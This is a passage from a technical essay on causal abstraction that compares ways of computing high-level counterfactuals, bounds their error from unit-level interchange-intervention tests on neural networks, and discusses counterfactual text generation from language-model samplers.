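When a deterministic low-level model is available, we could calculate the high-level counterfactuals from it. Beckers sketches a way to do this that requires the two families of probabilities mentioned earlier, one for the low-level values behind each high-level value and one for the low-level versions of each high-level intervention. Rischel and Weichwald already include the second family in their models, but they use it only for interventional predictions.

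D'Acunto and colleagues also require the abstraction map to have an inverse, which sends each high-level value to a low-level value that abstracts back to it. This inverse does not determine how often each low-level value occurs.

In the example with four variants, we need only the first family, because the drug is not merged with anything. A patient without variant A who took the drug and recovered must have variant B or D, with equal probability. Only patients with D needed the drug, so the answer is 1/2. We have to use all the evidence together when we invert τ. If we used only the absence of variant A, we would include variant C, which the recovery rules out, and get 2/3.

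Beckers sets the approach aside for three reasons. First, it requires a realistic SCM at the low level, and he sees little evidence that one always exists.

Second, many high-level concepts have no stable τ. Nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as a civil war or as inflation. Even where a deterministic process exists, it may be irrelevant to the high-level model's purpose. For example, a large language model samples its words using a deterministic pseudo-random number generator, but users normally treat the generator as an implementation detail and the output as random.

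The third reason is that setting a merged value is ambiguous, as in the clinic with two brands of a drug. A precise answer would need the kind of ad hoc assumptions Pearl found unavoidable even within a single model.

### Deterministic and chancy low levels

We can now compare the positions on the probability that the patient without variant A, who took the drug and recovered, would not have recovered without it. In the first case, the four variants determine recovery, as in the table. In the second, there are no variants B, C and D, so patients without variant A are all alike. Their recovery is random, with probability 1/3 without the drug and 2/3 with it. The high-level model is the same in both cases.

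| Position | Variants determine recovery | Chance all the way down |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 1/2 | A definite but unknown value from 1/2 to 1 |
| Dawid | 1/2, because the variants are real | No fact, or 2/3 with his independence assumption |
| Beckers's independence rule | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Inverting τ | 1/2 | Not applicable |

In the deterministic case, the low-level model determines the answer, and the independence rule gets it wrong. Beckers can't blame this on the high-level model being incomplete, even though it leaves out the variants. He holds that every realistic model has a complete and realistic extension, and his own argument shows that there is no realistic variable left to add here, so the model must already count as complete. His rule therefore conflicts with the low-level SCM, and anyone who has the SCM should prefer its answer because it is based on facts about the patient that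 the rule leaves out.

In the second case, Pearl's position is the hardest to defend, because it requires a hidden difference between patients who are alike in every real respect. Pearl can reply that the case never arises outside quantum physics, but that is an empirical claim for which the high-level model provides no evidence. If Dawid is right that there is no fact about the counterfactual, the abstraction has nothing to preserve and so cannot get it wrong. The independence rule at least gives a definite answer without adding hidden differences.

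Even if we apply the independence rule at both levels and the abstraction is interventionally consistent, the two sets of counterfactuals can still disagree. In the painkiller example, the low-level probability that a patient would feel relief at the low dose but not at the high dose is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At the high level, this becomes the contradiction that the patient both would and would not feel relief with the painkiller, which has probability 0. Beckers's earlier rule removes this conflict for patients who took nothing, since it gives 0.24 at both levels, but for a patient who felt relief at the low dose, it gives 0.4 at the low level and 0 at the high level.

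Dropping a variable causes a similar problem. In the smoking example, applying the rule to the probabilities linking smoking, tar and cancer produces the low-level model, and applying it after tar is removed produces the faulty high-level model. The two answers were 0.847 and 0.9. Here the completeness condition does exclude the high-level model, because it omits tar, which is a real cause of cancer. But many useful abstractions omit intermediate steps. To apply the rule to one of them, a modeller would first have to show that the omitted steps leave the potential outcomes independent, which can't be determined from the high-level probabilities.

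## How far do tests on individual units secure counterfactuals?

Tests on individual units secure counterfactuals about the units and interventions they cover, up to an error we can bound. If two models disagree on at most 1 per cent of units under each of two interventions, they differ by at most 2 percentage points on any joint counterfactual about those interventions. A perfect match between interventional distributions gives no such bound. However, the tests require running the same unit more than once, which is easy for a deterministic neural network but impossible for a patient.

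### Rerunning the same input

A deterministic network always computes the same output from the same input, so an analyst can treat an input as the unit and run it many times, with a different internal change each time. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses such runs to test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm.

In Geiger and colleagues' worked example, the input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm computes Y1 (whether the first pair matches) and Y2 (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether Y1 = Y2. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to Y1 and the other four to Y2.

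They compare the two models with *interchange interventions*:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the values of the chosen neurons.
2. Run it on a base input, but replace the values of those neurons with the recorded ones.
3. Make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the results.

Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. Under the algorithm, copying the four neurons for Y2 from the source run into the base run should change the output to True, and it does.

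The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each of Y1 and Y2, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources when both are replaced, each from its own source. Geiger and colleagues' code checks every case, and the network and the algorithm always agree.

Input-by-input agreement is stronger than agreement between output distributions, because errors on different inputs can't cancel out. The two coin models match in every distribution, but if U were a network's input, a single rerun with X set to 1 would distinguish them. The distribution over units also doesn't need to be matched separately. If the algorithm receives translations of the network's inputs, its input distribution is automatically the pushforward of the network's. All joint counterfactuals over the tested interventions then match under the translation, whatever the distribution of inputs in use.

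Because analysts can't try every combination in a large network, they usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of sampled interchange interventions for which the two outputs match. Even a perfect score supports only counterfactuals about the output, because the score doesn't measure intermediate variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* describes six controlled experiments, each with a deliberately faulty abstraction, in which this measure detected two of the faults.

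### Counterfactuals that the tests leave out

*Untested inputs.* The same study compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence, and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ random sequences of length ℓ. The number of tests needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to ℓ. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of inputs, about 3/p random tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. After 300 tests with no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is at most about 1 per cent, but only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

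Geiger and colleagues match neuron values to values of Y1 and Y2 by running inputs, so the match is undefined for neuron values that no input produces. Researchers often disable part of a network by setting its neurons to zero. If no input produces those zeros, interchange interventions provide no evidence about the effect of disabling that part.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proposes randomly disturbing neurons outside the abstraction and counting any effect on the output as an error. This test caught two faults that the same metrics missed without it. It works well for parts that an explanation treats as irrelevant, but it also penalises explanations that skip an intermediate step. For example, the algorithm is a correct abstraction of the shapes network but has no counterpart to its second hidden layer, and disturbing that layer could change the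 output.

Some counterfactuals about a network depend on how its input was produced. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. To know whether it would have predicted a higher rating if the food had been better, we need to know what the diner would have written, and we can't go back and serve the same diner better food to find out.

The validation study's benchmark includes a gas simulator that draws new random numbers for each run. Nothing links the randomness in one model to that in the other, so the study compares distributions, and it describes the results as interventional.

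### Approximate abstraction

Many high-level models are only approximately right. Beckers and colleagues use the example of El Niño, where a model with two summary variables replaces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. To measure the error, they first choose a distance between high-level states, which depends on what the researcher cares about, and then offer several ways to derive a distance between models from it.

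For models without probabilities, they take the largest difference between a unit's translated low-level outcome and its counterpart's outcome, over all units and allowed interventions, using the best available unit map. For probabilistic models, their expected distance, described earlier, averages over units instead. Another version replaces the average with the share of units whose outcomes differ by at least β. A further version also averages over the low-level ways to carry out a high-level intervention, because some are less likely than others. For example, a heater with a fan is unlikely to warm a room by overheating one corner.

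Other definitions compare distributions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) averages the distance between interventional distributions, so an error of zero means only that those distributions match. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines a separate error for each layer of Pearl's hierarchy, so it is clear what kind of question a small error covers.

| Measure | What it compares | How it combines the differences |
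|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, no probabilities | Matched units | Worst unit, worst intervention |
| Beckers and colleagues, expected distance | Matched units | Average unit, worst intervention |
| Beckers and colleagues, share differing by β | Matched units | Share of units, worst intervention |
| Beckers and colleagues, exact probabilistic abstraction | Distributions | Must be equal for every intervention |
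| *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* | Distributions | Average over interventions and environments |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Outputs for matched inputs | Share of sampled interventions |

Small low-level errors can also grow when we apply τ. In the referendum, a low-level model that is wrong about one of 99 votes can predict the wrong winner. Beckers and colleagues therefore multiply the error by a factor that reflects how much τ can magnify it.

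### From mismatched units to counterfactual error

Suppose a unit map pushes the low-level distribution forward to the high-level one, and the models disagree on at most a fraction ε of units under each intervention. We want to find the probability that a unit would have specified outcomes under k different interventions.

Let D be the set of units for which the models disagree under at least one of the k interventions. Each intervention contributes at most ε, so P_L(D) ≤ kε. A unit outside D meets all the conditions of the query in both models or fails in both. Therefore

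|P_L(query) − P_H(query)| ≤ P_L(D) ≤ kε.

With ε = 0, this is the exact transfer result.

Now suppose we condition on evidence E, such as the output that actually occurred. Here k must also count the condition in which we observed the evidence, which is usually the empty intervention. Let e be the probability of the evidence, and a the probability of the evidence together with the outcome in question. The answer is a/e, and the models differ by at most kε on both a and e. Therefore

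|a_L/e_L − a_H/e_H| ≤ |a_L − a_H|/e_L + (a_H/e_H) · |e_H − e_L|/e_L ≤ 2kε/P_L(E).

A more careful argument removes the factor of 2. Let r be the high-level answer. Give each unit a score of 1 − r if it fits the evidence and has the outcome in question, −r if it fits the evidence but lacks the outcome, and 0 if it does not fit the evidence. The average score in the high-level model is 0. A unit's scores in the two models differ only if the unit is in D, and then by at most 1, so the low-level average is within kε of 0. The low-level average also equals P_L(E) times the difference between the two answers, so the answers differ by at most kε/P_L(E).

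Suppose a bank's network rejects 20 per cent of loan applications. It also rejects 20 per cent when an analyst replaces the values of the neurons for the applicant's postcode with those from one particular application. A simple algorithm has the same two rejection rates. The algorithm implies that 60 per cent of rejected applicants would have been approved after the replacement.

If we know only that the rates match, the bounds for two binary outcomes allow any figure from 0 to 100 per cent for the network.

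In the algorithm, 12 per cent of all applicants are rejected but would have been approved after the replacement. If the network and the algorithm disagree on at most 1 per cent of applications in each condition, the figure for the network is between 10 and 14 per cent. The share of the network's rejected applicants who would have been approved is between 40 and 80 per cent by the simpler bound, and between 50 and 70 per cent by the tighter one.

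| What we know about the network and the algorithm | Rejected applicants the network would have approved |
|---|---|
| Rejection rates match exactly | 0 to 100% |
| They disagree on at most 1% of applications in each condition | 50 to 70% |
| They disagree on at most 0.1% in each condition | 59 to 61% |
| They never disagree | 60% |

Unit-level tests help less when the evidence is rare. If the network rejected only 2 per cent of applications, a disagreement rate of 1 per cent in each condition would be consistent with any answer. The network might reject the same 2 per cent in both conditions, while the algorithm approves half of them only without the replacement and the other half only with it. Among applicants rejected without the replacement, the share who would have been approved with it would then be zero for the network and 100 per cent for the algorithm.

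The bound also needs a disagreement rate for each intervention in the query. If accuracy averages 99 per cent over ten equally common interventions, the disagreement rate for one of them could still be 10 per cent. The analyst can avoid this problem by running the same applications in every condition in the query and counting those with any mismatch. The proportion with a mismatch directly estimates the share of units in D and can replace kε in the bound.

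An expected distance can also give us ε. If different high-level states are always at least 1 apart, an expected distance of α means the models disagree on at most a fraction α of units. For continuous outcomes, the expected distance can be small even if every unit has a tiny error, and these errors matter if the question involves a threshold.

### Text from a random sampler

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler draws one at random. The unit therefore has to include the sampler's noise as well as the prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) that samplers with identical token probabilities can produce different counterfactual text.

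The Gumbel-max sampler, a common choice, adds independent Gumbel noise to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. If we keep the noise and change the probabilities, another token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) calls this property counterfactual stability and acknowledges that data alone cannot distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities.

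Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, defend their use of Gumbel noise on grounds of precedent and simplicity. They show that if a sampler adds independent noise to each token's score and picks the highest, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution to reproduce the model's probabilities. But a sampler can instead use inverse transform sampling, which lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a single random point, and picks the token whose segment contains it.

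Chatzi and colleagues compared the two samplers on Llama 3 8B-Instruct by changing one token in a response and regenerating the rest. With both samplers, reusing the original noise kept the new text closer to the original than drawing fresh noise did. The new text stayed closer with Gumbel-max than with inverse transform sampling.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that keeping the token-level noise can preserve the wrong thing. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion? We can add some probabilities to their example:

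| Option | Meeting the bear | Meeting the lion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face the bear: 0.5 | A cautious action: 0.2 |
| 2 | Hide: 0.3 | Face the lion: 0.5 |
| 3 | Run away: 0.2 | Another cautious action: 0.3 |

The answer depends on which noise we carry over from the bear to the lion.

| Noise carried over | Probability of facing the lion |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise for each option number | 1 |
| Inverse transform noise, with options in numerical order | 2/3 |
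| None (fresh noise) | 1/2 |
| Gumbel noise for "cautious" and "courageous" | 0 |

With Gumbel noise for the option numbers, the model is certain to choose option 2 again, because its probability grows by the largest factor.

Pona and colleagues instead introduce an abstraction Y, which describes what an action means in its context. They infer the noise behind the observed value of Y, use it to predict Y in the new situation, and then choose among the actions that fit the prediction, weighting each by its ordinary probability. In the lion scene, Y stays "cautious", so the model chooses option 1 with probability 0.4 and option 3 with probability 0.6. The method needs only samples from the language model, not access to its internals.

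They prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the noise gives back the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation. But all four choices of noise in the table pass this test, so passing it doesn't show which one is right. The noise for Y is a modelling choice too. In one of their experiments, on annotated adventure games, the situation and the action fully determine Y, so Y has no noise of its own. Their formulas, read literally, would then leave the ordinary probabilities unchanged. The shifts they report therefore require treating the choice of action and its classification as a single noisy mechanism.

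Their other experiments measured how often the most likely value of Y changed between the original text and its counterfactual. Y was either a category from a trained classifier (a profession or an emotion) or a topic chosen by another language model. In one experiment, GPT2-XL completed 250 short biographies, and the intervention altered its internal representations to steer it from male to female subjects. In the other, two small models continued Reddit comments after a change to the last token of the prompt.

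| Text and model | Y | Changed with token-level noise | Changed with abstract method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Topic | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Topic | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotion | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Topic | 67% | 41% |

The abstract method kept Y the same far more often, but it is designed to do so, and the experiments use the same classification of the text to guide the method and to score it. They also compare it only with token-level Gumbel noise. A lower rate of change is not always better. Ravfogel and colleagues used token-level counterfactuals to show that steering a model's gender representation has unwanted side effects, such as changing a person's profession. A method that keeps the profession fixed would miss that effect.

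We can check a token-level counterfactual if we know which sampler produced the text and have a record of its noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can rerun the model with the same noise after changing a word. We can't check the abstract model's answer this way, because the sampler only uses noise to draw tokens and has no separate noise for abstract variables such as caution or courage.
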